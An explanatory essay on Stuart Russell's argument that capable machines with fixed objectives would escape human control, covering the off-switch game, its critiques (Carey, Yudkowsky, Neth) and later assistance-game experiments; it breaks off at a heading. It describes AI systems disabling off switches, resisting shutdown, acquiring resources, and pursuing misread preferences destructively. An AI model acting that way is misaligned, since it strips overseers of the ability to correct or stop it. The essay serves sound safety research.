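# Stuart Russell's essay "If We Succeed": loss of control, human enfeeblement and machines unsure of our preferences

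## What the essay argues

*If We Succeed* (2022) is an essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, about what would happen if artificial intelligence research achieved its founding goal of building machines with general-purpose intelligence. Russell warns that machines pursuing fixed objectives would probably escape human control once they became capable enough. He also warns that even well-behaved machines could enfeeble people, who would lose skill, vigour and self-direction as machines took over running civilisation. He therefore wants to rebuild the field around machines that are unsure what people want.

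Russell gives this warning as an insider who wrote the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig and founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. He became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Stuart Russell*. The essay appeared in "AI & Society", the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. James Manyika (2022), in *Getting AI Right*, his introduction as guest editor, counts 25 essays in ten sections and notes that the journal had last given a volume to AI in 1988. The contents list that Struntz (2022) printed with *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"* has Russell's piece in the opening section, "On beginnings & progress", beside a history of AI by Nigel Shadbolt. That section suits the first half of the essay, which surveys AI research and makes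 some forecasts for the next decade, while the second half contains the argument.

Little of the argument was new. Russell had set it out at length in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), and the essay shares whole paragraphs with "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control", a short chapter he wrote for the collection *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. Unlike the chapter, the *Daedalus* essay includes the survey, an estimate of what general-purpose AI would be worth, and the passage on enfeeblement.

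### The standard model

An agent, in Russell's usage, is anything that perceives and acts: a person, a robot, a company, even a thermostat. A machine's objective is whatever its designers built it to achieve, and they usually write it as a function that gives each possible outcome a score. An agent is rational if it picks the actions that it can expect to achieve its objective. When outcomes are uncertain, this becomes a sum. Let U(o) be the score, or utility, of an outcome o, and P(o | a) the probability that action a leads to o. The expected utility of the action is then

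EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

and a rational agent takes the action for which this sum is highest. Say a delivery van wants to lose as few minutes as possible. The motorway takes 30 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes when there is a jam, so it costs 36 minutes on average. A back road always takes 40. The van should take the motorway, although it will sometimes regret it.

Russell traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they showed that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be treated as maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. AI researchers in the 1940s and 1950s needed a definition of intelligence and settled on this one.

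The standard model is Russell's name for what they did with it. People supply a fixed, known objective and the machine optimises it. In satellite navigation, the designers supply a cost function, such as minutes of driving, and a goal, the destination; the program then searches through sequences of turns for the cheapest one that ends at the goal. A Go program that learns by reinforcement starts with less. It plays, receives rewards (1 for a win and 0 for a loss, say) and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks a move in each position, so as to raise the expected value of

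r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The two programs work very differently, but in both the objective comes from outside and is complete before the machine starts. Control theorists, statisticians and economists proceed in much the same way, so Russell's complaint reaches well beyond AI.

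### General-purpose AI and what it would be worth

The essay defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans can. Russell does not expect AI to pass human intelligence on a particular day, because he thinks a single scale of intelligence makes no sense for machines. For example, a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, and a chess program is the reverse. By the time AI systems were general across all kinds of thinking, their speed, memory and ability to take in data would already have put them far ahead of people in many of them, and a direct comparison would be meaningless.

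To show why people will try to build such systems anyway, Russell puts a price on them. Suppose general-purpose AI gave everyone on Earth the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States, a level he picks "somewhat arbitrarily" as respectable. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. No new inventions are necessary for this; the machines would only have to apply existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. (The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010.) If the extra income continues for ever and future income loses value at 5 percent a year, its present value is

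(750 − 76) / 0.05 = 13,480

in trillions of dollars, or about $13.5 quadrillion.

Russell also gives lower values for a gradual arrival, $9.4 quadrillion over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion over twenty, but doesn't show how he models the phase-in. If the extra income grew in equal yearly steps, the total would be $10.9 quadrillion for a ten-year phase-in and $8.8 quadrillion for a twenty-year one. If it all arrived at once in the eleventh year, the total would be $8.3 quadrillion, and if it arrived in the twenty-first, $5.1 quadrillion. Russell's figures lie between these totals, which would fit a phase-in that starts slowly and speeds up.

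The estimate is very rough. It subtracts no costs, and a discount rate of 10 percent would halve it. Manyika calls it a "directional estimate", which seems right and is nearly enough for Russell's purpose. He wants to show that the prize is far larger than current investment, so the pull on companies and governments will grow as the goal comes closer. The weak point is that the $13.5 quadrillion is a gain to the whole world, while investors care about the part they can keep. But even one percent of it is about $135 trillion. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected AI capital spending in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026, and one percent of Russell's prize is some two hundred times that amount. In a talk two years after the essay, Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, put the figure at around $15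 quadrillion and compared it to a magnetic force that pulls harder at every step.

Russell goes further and writes that the momentum "appears unstoppable". The huge sum explains why people keep trying, but it is little evidence that nothing could stop them. One of Russell's own examples suggests that something could. Nuclear power was valuable too, but accidents slowed its growth. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), a magazine article drawn from his book, he recalls that from 1991 to 2010 the industry added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster.

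### The argument for loss of control

If the incentives are that strong, Russell argues, people should ask what happens when the effort succeeds. Alan Turing asked in 1951. Machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", he predicted, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". (The essay places these words in a lecture in Manchester; the *Digital Humanism* chapter credits them to a BBC radio talk of the same year.) Turing's prediction has no mechanism in it. Russell supplies one, and his argument comes apart into five premises:

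1. Human power over the world and over other species comes from human intelligence. This is a broad empirical claim, which Russell mostly takes for granted. His 2019 article has a supporting case: chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, and still survive only because people allow it.
2. People will build machines of superhuman intelligence. This is a forecast. Behind it stand the incentives and a challenge to doubters: what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain? The challenge makes such machines look possible and gives no date for them.
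3. Those machines will pursue fixed objectives that people have put into them. This is an empirical claim about engineering practice, and it can stop being true if the practice changes.
4. People cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly for the real world. This is empirical too, and Russell supports it chiefly with stories, such as the genie whose third wish always goes on undoing the first two. In the 2024 talk it is a machine that prevents climate change by eliminating the people who cause it.
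5. A sufficiently capable machine will take preemptive steps to secure its objective. This one is an argument, and it follows from the definition of a rational agent.

The reasoning behind the fifth premise is as follows. Suppose a machine is certain to succeed if it stays on, but people will switch it off one time in ten. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 percent. Tampering with the switch is therefore the rational choice, unless the objective penalizes it or it has some other drawback. More computers and money also usually help, whatever the goal. The chapter names acquiring resources and defending against interference as the two kinds of step that follow.

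Russell thinks a highly competent machine with an imperfectly stated objective is enough for humans to lose control. The machine does not need to be conscious, invent its own goals or fear death, just as a chess program does not need to feel anything about its queen to protect it.

Many researchers disagree with Russell, and his 2019 article answers several of them by name. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, held that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds it in. Russell replied that it will arise anyway, as a subgoal of any objective, because it is hard to achieve anything when you are dead. This is a good reply for a machine with a long-running task in the open world, but "any objective" is too strong. A program that must return a proof within one second, and whose score depends on nothing that happens later, has little to gain from surviving past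 that second. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert society without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell has the stronger argument here. The machine may understand the trouble perfectly well, but if its objective leaves out the things people are losing, that understanding doesn't change which plan scores highest.

The third premise has become outdated the fastest. In 2022 Russell wrote that the dangerous objectives would be ones "that we ourselves have inserted", but in the 2024 talk he said that large language models do not optimise a fixed objective of that kind. Companies train them to imitate people, he argued, and the simplest way to imitate people, who have goals, is to have similar goals. His example was the chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them, which is a normal aim for a human but a deviant one for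 a machine. Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026) reports that he applies the same reasoning to self-preservation and preemptive action against humans, which AI systems could learn from human data.

Russell now has two explanations for why a machine might protect itself. In the essay, the machine works out that it should, while in the later account it may simply have copied the habit. The second explanation doesn't require a fixed objective, so the objection that today's systems aren't built with one doesn't apply to it. It also means that researchers have to test the fifth premise by observation, because Russell can no longer derive it.

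### From "very little chance" to "almost inevitable"

Russell says there is "very little chance" of specifying objectives so well that more capable machines pursuing them are guaranteed to benefit people. He also says the standard model makes it "almost inevitable" that machines will take control. The second claim is much stronger than the first, which only denies a guarantee, and things without a guarantee often turn out fine. People routinely run hospitals and sign contracts without fully stating their objectives, and when something goes wrong they usually notice and fix it.

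A faulty objective leads to a takeover only if several other conditions hold. The objective must leave out preferences that matter, and the machine's best plan must violate them. The machine must also have enough reach and time for seizing resources to help it achieve that objective. A route-finder with a faulty objective, for example, would only make the drive to the airport slower. Finally, people must fail to notice the mistake until the machine can resist correction.

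Safety therefore depends mostly on the preemptive steps. If a capable machine blocks correction, a mistake that would otherwise be easy to fix becomes permanent, and people can no longer rely on trial and error. The risk could also accumulate as more systems are built. Suppose, for illustration, that each new system had a one percent chance of an uncorrectable error, independently of the others. After 300 systems, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Russell does not make this calculation, but he describes the problem as keeping power "forever" over more powerful entities. When Whitworth (2025) interviewed him for *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he compared it to the whole world boarding a plane that never lands and has never had a test flight.

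Read this way, "almost inevitable" is defensible if the world keeps deploying very capable machines with wide scope and fixed objectives. It is overstated for the standard model in general, which also covers satellite navigation. Russell thinks people can abandon the standard model, so he is not predicting doom. He told Whitworth that safe superintelligence is possible, by a "long, narrow, difficult" path that the industry is not following.

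Russell's remedy is to build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, which the essay defines as people's rankings of lotteries over complete futures. The machines start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Russell formalises this as an assistance game, in which a human knows the reward function and a machine must maximise it without knowing it. He expects such a machine to accept correction, including being switched off.

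### Who would adopt it, and who would not

A sound design protects people only if developers use it, and Russell thinks agreement on design is feasible. Researchers would first have to settle on templates for provably beneficial machines, his term for machines whose benefit to humans follows mathematically from stated assumptions. Lawmakers would then have something concrete to require. Companies would have a reason to go along, since one company's disaster would hurt all the others. There is also a precedent, because phone applications already have to meet software standards that a machine can check.

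Russell is "less sanguine" about enforcement. The next "Dr. Evil" might remove the safeguards, deploy a badly designed system to take over the world, and destroy it instead. Russell sees this as a hugely magnified version of the malware problem, which nobody has solved. In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, the solution is to ban intelligent machines altogether; Russell hopes that a solution to malware would suggest something less drastic. He adds that ordinary people might also misuse the machines by asking for too much help, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*.

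The hopeful half of this has held up worse than the gloomy half. In the 2024 talk, Russell complained of the industry's "extreme reluctance" to accept any enforceable regulation and of repeated attempts to define general-purpose systems out of the European Union's AI Act. He told Whitworth that the head of one large AI company expected no effective regulation without a Chernobyl-scale disaster. According to Bove, Russell believes that the chief executives would all like to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. These accounts call for some caution because Russell is reporting what other people think. Still, they fit the essay's economic argument that every company gains from an industry with a good safety record, but each is tempted to get there first by the $13.5 quadrillion at stake.

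Russell's later proposals rely less on goodwill. In the 2024 talk he asked governments to draw red lines. He argued that "safe" is too vague and too dependent on culture for anyone to prove, but that some behaviour is plainly unsafe and fairly easy to define, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will not do these things, as makers of medicines and aircraft must do for their products. An off switch and a detector that nobody can remove would serve as a backup. Russell accepts that companies cannot currently meet this standard. He compares them to an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers and then asked the regulator to overlook the passengers the birds ate, and he blames the technology the companies chose.

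To deal with Dr. Evil, who ignores regulators, Russell turned to hardware. Today a computer runs more or less whatever software it receives. With proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, a program comes with a formal proof that it obeys stated rules, and the machine checks the proof before running the program. Checking can be quick even when finding the proof was hard, and no central authority has to issue certificates. Russell also proposed designing software so that it won't run on chips that don't check proofs, which would give everyone a reason to switch to chips that do.

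Hardware checks answer the malware comparison because they don't need the villain's cooperation. But somebody must write the rules in a form that a chip can check. "Does not copy itself" might be written that way. It is much harder to see how "does not help a terrorist" could be, when the program is a neural network and the harm depends on who is asking and why. The approach also leaves a gap for chips already in use. Russell told Whitworth that hardware checks were his best bet and that building them would be a challenge.

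By November 2026 he was connecting the idea to a more immediate worry, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said that such models could pose a threat of that order within a year, since users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the software. He suggested building a security lock into chips during production that users cannot remove. He also wanted a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents, which would be difficult to build because it would need a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

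## What has been proved about machines unsure of our preferences

Besides locks on chips, which are a backstop against machines that resist control, Russell's main hope is for machines that have no reason to resist. His case for them is mathematical and starts from the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two Berkeley colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

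### The assistance game

In the simplest version, one human and one machine share a reward function that only the human knows. The machine starts with a prior, a probability for each set of preferences the human might have, and revises it by Bayes' rule as it watches her. If θ is one possible set of preferences and a is something she does, then

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

so preferences that made her action likely gain probability. Say tea drinkers reach for the kettle nine times in ten and coffee drinkers three times in ten. A machine that thought the two equally likely, and then sees her reach for the kettle, should now be 75 percent sure that she wants tea.

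Russell counts almost everything people do as evidence of their preferences, including commands, permissions, inaction and the institutions they build. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine infers a reward function from the behavior of someone going about her business. In an assistance game, she knows the machine is there and may act partly to teach it, which the machine can take into account. The machine still needs a realistic model of how people act on their preferences. Russell gives the example of a lost chess game, from which a machine that assumed perfect play would conclude that the loser wanted to lose.

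A machine's uncertainty about a person's preferences affects its behavior only if more evidence about them can arrive before it decides. Suppose a machine is about to book a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it can never learn more, it may as well use the average, 10, and book. It then behaves exactly like a standard-model machine with a fixed objective.

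Russell lists three results about machines that solve assistance games:

- Such a machine has nonnegative value to the human, meaning that she is at least as well off with it as without it. This holds under assumptions about which preferences the prior allows for and how biased it is.
- A machine that is uncertain about her preferences has a nonnegative incentive to let her switch it off.
- The machine will generally be "minimally invasive" and leave alone the parts of the world whose value to her it doesn't know. Even if it knows nothing at all about her preferences, it will still take actions that give her more options.

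Russell cites Rohin Shah and colleagues' *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) for minimal invasiveness. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain this behavior, because a machine that thinks a change is as likely to please people as to annoy them has no reason to avoid it. The machine also needs evidence of what people like. As the paper's title suggests, the current state of the world provides some, because people have already arranged much of it to suit themselves.

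### The off-switch game

The result about switching off matters most, because it answers the claim that a capable machine will take preemptive steps against interference. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) prove it in *The Off-Switch Game* for a game with a single decision. The machine can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the machine off.

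Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through the hotel example, which comes from Russell's 2019 book. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the machine asks first, Alice will say yes whenever the hotel is worth more than nothing to her. That has a probability of 0.6, and the average value in those cases is 30. Otherwise she says no and the score is 0. Asking is therefore worth

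0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

which is 8 more than booking at once. In general, if U is the value of the action to the human, the machine's incentive to defer is

Δ = min { E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

The expression before the comma is what the machine gains by asking instead of switching itself off, and the one after it is what it gains by asking instead of acting. For Alice's hotel they are 30 × 0.6 = 18 and 20 × 0.4 = 8, and the smaller is the 8 found above. Neither can be negative, so the machine never expects to lose by asking. If it thinks the action might be good and might be bad, it expects to gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a well-known theorem of decision theory uses the same reasoning to show that free information never makes a rational agent expect to do worse.

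The proof depends on Alice's answer reflecting her interests. If she said yes 60 percent of the time whatever the hotel was like, asking would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the machine should book at once for an expected 10. The incentive to ask also shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that the booking is good for her. If it estimates the booking's value at between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Questions carry no penalty in the game, but if interrupting Alice took even one point from her, that would be enough here to stop the machine from asking.

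An overconfident machine is hard to correct, but designers can't fix this by making it as unsure as possible, because it then wouldn't be much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how useful a machine would be at different levels of uncertainty, and found that it does best when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

### When people give wrong answers

Russell's essay says the machine will "in general" let a human switch it off, but doesn't mention that this result assumes the human is rational. "The Off-Switch Game" is more careful, noting that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch. When the human can make mistakes, the machine has to weigh its uncertainty about her preferences against the chance that she is wrong.

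Neth shows how few mistakes it takes. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because she is lying, fooling herself or talking on a bad line. She then turns down a hotel she would like or accepts one she would dislike. For the machine that expects a value between −10 and 90, asking is now worth

0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This equals 40, the value of booking at once, when ε = 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. If Alice misleads the machine more often than that, it does better by not asking. For the less confident machine, with its range of −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until Alice misleads it about 31 percent of the time. So a low rate of misleading answers removes the reason to defer mainly when the machine is already fairly sure what Alice wants.

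Such a machine may still be willing to hear Alice's answer. At an error rate of 2 percent it loses nothing by listening, but it would book the hotel even if she said no, because it would attribute her refusal to error. Neth adds that some machines might not value listening. For example, engineers might build them to give extra weight to the worst case, and agents of that kind sometimes rationally avoid information that could mislead them.

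One reply is that a machine shouldn't always obey people who are mistaken, as the toddler example shows. Neth accepts this for a machine with a reasonable prior. But with a strange prior, the same reasoning could justify something terrible, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. The machine assigns a high probability to the plan being right and calculates that people's answers may mislead it, so it doesn't ask them. Researchers turned to uncertain machines because nobody could write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard.

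This seriously weakens the case for the word "provably", but does less damage to the general idea, which Neth does not refute. A machine's tolerance for human error also depends on the stakes. If it assigns even a small probability to a catastrophic outcome, its expected loss from acting without asking is large, so it will keep asking people who are often wrong. Whether it assigns catastrophe that probability again depends on its prior.

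### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Mistakes aren't the only reason for a machine to act unasked. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper with Russell as co-author, keep the human perfectly rational but no longer assume that she knows everything the machine knows. In their main example a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code scores as follows:

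| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, a user on version 1.0 should refuse, since the code is worth −1 to her on average, and a user on version 2.0 should accept. The average score is then (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, because the machine now runs the code worth +3 that the version 1.0 user would have refused for fear of a crash.

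The natural remedy is for the machine to tell the user which code it has. The machine could then always ask, and she would approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average score of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But in some games, letting the machine say a little more makes it defer less, and giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the file game, showing the user her full version number raises the best average score from 1 to 4/3, but the machine then stops asking about one of the two kinds of code.

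Garber and colleagues worry about this even though the machine skips the question only when doing so raises the human's own score, because that score may not capture everything she cares about. Their reason is fair, and it brings back the problem that assistance games were supposed to solve. They leave open how often such situations arise in practice. The risk is probably greatest with very capable machines, which may have far more information than they could explain to anyone.

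### When the machine starts from the wrong assumptions

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, looks at machines that may have a programming error. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which, so it is worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead, which gives 2 or 54. When she orders this machine to shut down, it treats the order as evidence about θ, but it calculates a gain from either value and carries on. One time in twenty, the machine has the error and θ is 1, so she loses 50 points, which averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases. The other cases can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2 to her.

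Evidence can only shift a machine's beliefs among the possibilities it already considers. Carey agrees that the off-switch theorem holds if the prior and the reward model contain no errors, but people want an off switch precisely because something else might go wrong. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the machine is faulty. In the example, a hard-coded switch makes the human's average score positive again, until the machine finds a way to avoid the situations in which she can use it.

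Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group sceptical of Russell's approach, makes a related argument about "fully updated deference", set out in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In the off-switch game, a machine can learn what the human thinks only by letting her use the switch, but a machine in the real world could refuse to be switched off, go on studying people, and act once it had learned all it could. If Alice's diary were as reliable as her answer, acting on the diary would be worth the same 18 as asking her, and the machine would no longer have any positive incentive to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model. The lack of incentive becomes dangerous when the machine's way of learning leads it to the wrong preferences, as in the post's cartoon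 example, where the machine asks people for their favourite colour, kills them, and fills the universe with paperclips in that colour.

Russell replied that finding a rule for learning preferences is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a huge number. He also maintained that the machine would let itself be switched off, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that such a rule would be progress but not that the machine would let itself be switched off. In his view, a machine with a perfect rule would do what people want but still not let them shut it down, and one with a flawed rule would do the wrong thing.

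A better reply to Yudkowsky's objection is that if the machine's prior includes people's true preferences and it learns from them correctly, it will refuse to be switched off only when switching it off would be a mistake. Full updating is then harmless, and the danger comes from a bad prior, as in Carey's example. This narrows the objection considerably but doesn't remove it, since nobody knows how to write a prior that good. Uncertainty can provide a period in which the machine still has a lot to learn from people and therefore has reason to defer to them.

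A bad prior doesn't always lead to failure, though. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. A literal-minded robot reasons that someone building the tall shape would have made this move half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the wide shape was b, Bayes' rule raises it to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.2, the new probability is a third, so the robot completes the tall shape. If b is below a third, nothing the person does can prevent this.

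A robot that reads her move as a signal does much better. It reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top to make that clear, so it becomes almost certain that she wants the wide one. This works even if b was 1 percent, provided the robot assumes she is rational enough. It fails if b was zero, so it doesn't help with Carey's kind of error, where the truth isn't among the possibilities the robot considers.

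### Whether there is a utility function to learn

All these results assume that people have preferences a machine could in principle represent as a score. Spizzirri (2026) denies this in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function has to rank any two outcomes. If Berlin is right, no such function can represent human values completely, so the machine in an assistance game is trying to learn a function that doesn't exist.

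Engineers can respond by giving the machine several objectives and having it rule out only the options that are worse than another on every objective. Spizzirri replies that to choose among the remaining options, the machine must weight the objectives after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which isn't practical on a large scale.

Berlin's view is influential but far from settled, and the off-switch theorem requires less than this objection supposes. If Alice never errs, asking her always gives the better of two outcomes, and she only has to say which she prefers, without assigning numbers to them. Numbers are needed once she makes mistakes, because the machine then has to compare the size of possible gains and losses. If she can't compare the outcomes, perhaps because one is more just and the other more merciful, the theorem gives no guidance. Russell's essay acknowledges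 some related problems, including how to weigh the preferences of different people and what to do about preferences that change with experience.

### How hard the game is to play

Even with a good prior, a machine may need an impossible amount of computation to work out what to do. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), another paper Russell co-wrote, analyses a game of many rounds. In each round the human finds out what she wants and acts. The machine sees her action, but not what she wants, and responds. She has to choose actions that are useful and also show the machine what she wants, so the two players must develop a kind of private language. If there are ten things she might want and each player has ten possible actions, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies, far too many to try one by one.

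The solution treats the machine's strategy as a phrasebook with one response for each human action. Every new entry helps less than it would have in a thinner book, and fast methods exist for finding good solutions to problems with such diminishing returns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, their algorithms earn on average at least a share of

1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The total shortfall from that share grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree on a code beforehand, it grows only as about √T.

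They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63 percent unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a huge class of problems most computer scientists consider intractable. The 63 percent guarantee covers the worst case, and many games are easier. The block-building game belongs to a class that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can solve exactly and quickly, and a 2025 system called AssistanceZero plays more complicated assistance games well, though without a guarantee of this kind.

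The guarantee covers total reward, so it doesn't show whether the machine would let anyone switch it off. It also requires the human to follow her own learning algorithm, and it doesn't cover a machine that influences what she will want later. Most importantly, the machine sees the true score after every round. Outside a game, it would have to get that score from people, who can be mistaken about how well things went.

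## What AI systems have shown since 2022

### An assistance game in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, built an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players make things out of blocks, to see how a trained machine would play it (*AssistanceZero*, 2025). A person copies a house from a blueprint. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the blueprint. Earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰.

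The two players share a score. It rises by 1 when either player brings the building closer to the blueprint and falls by 1 when either takes it further away. Suppose the assistant is 70 percent sure that a stone block belongs in a certain spot. Placing one there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the assistant is 40 percent sure, placing the block is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to wait and watch.

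A standard reinforcement learning method, which learned from the score alone, failed at this game. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing moves. Its neural network uses what has happened so far to estimate how likely each type of block is to belong in each spot in the grid, and to predict what the person will do next. AssistanceZero then plans by tree search, as the Go and chess program AlphaZero does. It simulates sequences of moves, using its predictions to estimate the person's replies and the score, and picks the move that turns out best.

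Training an assistant this way requires a good model of the person it will help. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans for training the assistant. The two that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants, which supports Russell's warning about the lost chess game. The best ones imitated recordings of five people and added some planning.

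| Assistant | Actions by simulated human | Share of house built by assistant | Rating by real participants (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from only 16 people, but the gap between 1.7 and 3.1 is much larger than the margins of error, which are 0.3 and 0.4. Participants particularly liked how the assistant responded to correction. When they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind commercial chatbots, because Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't easily apply it to the game. So the experiment shows that a machine can be quite helpful while unsure of the goal, but it doesn't show that this approach works better than reinforcement learning from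 human feedback.

It shows much less about control. The game has no off switch, and the assistant would gain nothing by resisting the person. The assistant also trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, so its prior was roughly right, and nobody knows how to ensure that outside a game.

Laidlaw and colleagues made a small change to the assistant's reward that bears on control. While trying to make the standard method work, they rewarded the assistant only for correct blocks it placed itself. They warn in a footnote that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. They don't report that it did, but the change gave it an incentive to do so.

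### From blocks to conversation

In his 2024 talk, Russell said that assistance-game products good enough to replace ChatGPT were "still some distance away". Laidlaw and colleagues outline a way to train a language model using an assistance game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk to it over many turns, and another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that merely fooled the user would get a low score.

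*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest attempt so far. The researchers trained a small language model to assist a simulated user whose information and goals the model couldn't see. The model could ask a question or submit its answer. It could also write a draft, predict the user's reply, and revise the draft before showing it. Its reward was the task score minus a small penalty for the user's effort. On hard mathematics problems, this method reached 79.6 percent accuracy, compared with 74.1 percent for a plainer form of reinforcement learning. Training the model to predict replies also meant that users had to write 8 percent fewer replies in coding and 17 percent fewer in writing.

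Encouraging the model to ask more questions lowered its score in every kind of task. That fits the off-switch mathematics, in which even a small disruption can outweigh the value of asking. But a machine that can predict a person's answer has less reason to wait for it, which was Yudkowsky's worry about deference. Zeng and colleagues want their model to ask whenever only the user has the information. Their experiments measure how well it collaborates but don't test whether it would let anyone stop it.

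*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) takes up another idea from Russell's essay, that a machine ignorant of people's preferences can still give them more options. Its coding assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make, without trying to work out what the programmer wants. A language model estimates the probability of each stretch of existing code, and the training example ends before that probability drops below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three have a joint probability of 0.77 and the fourth brings it down to 0.38. The assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

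Ellis and colleagues built an assistant that uses a person's freedom of action as a substitute for her unknown reward, a method they class as a special case of an assistance game. In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them more often. The method is an attractive way to avoid guessing at preferences, although competitive programming is a narrow test of it.

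Training with simulated users has become common, but most of these users are language models playing a role. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic study of how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's work with real people. Because that choice mattered so much in Minecraft, good results with a simulated user are weak evidence that an assistant will work well with people.

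### Do today's models fit the standard model?
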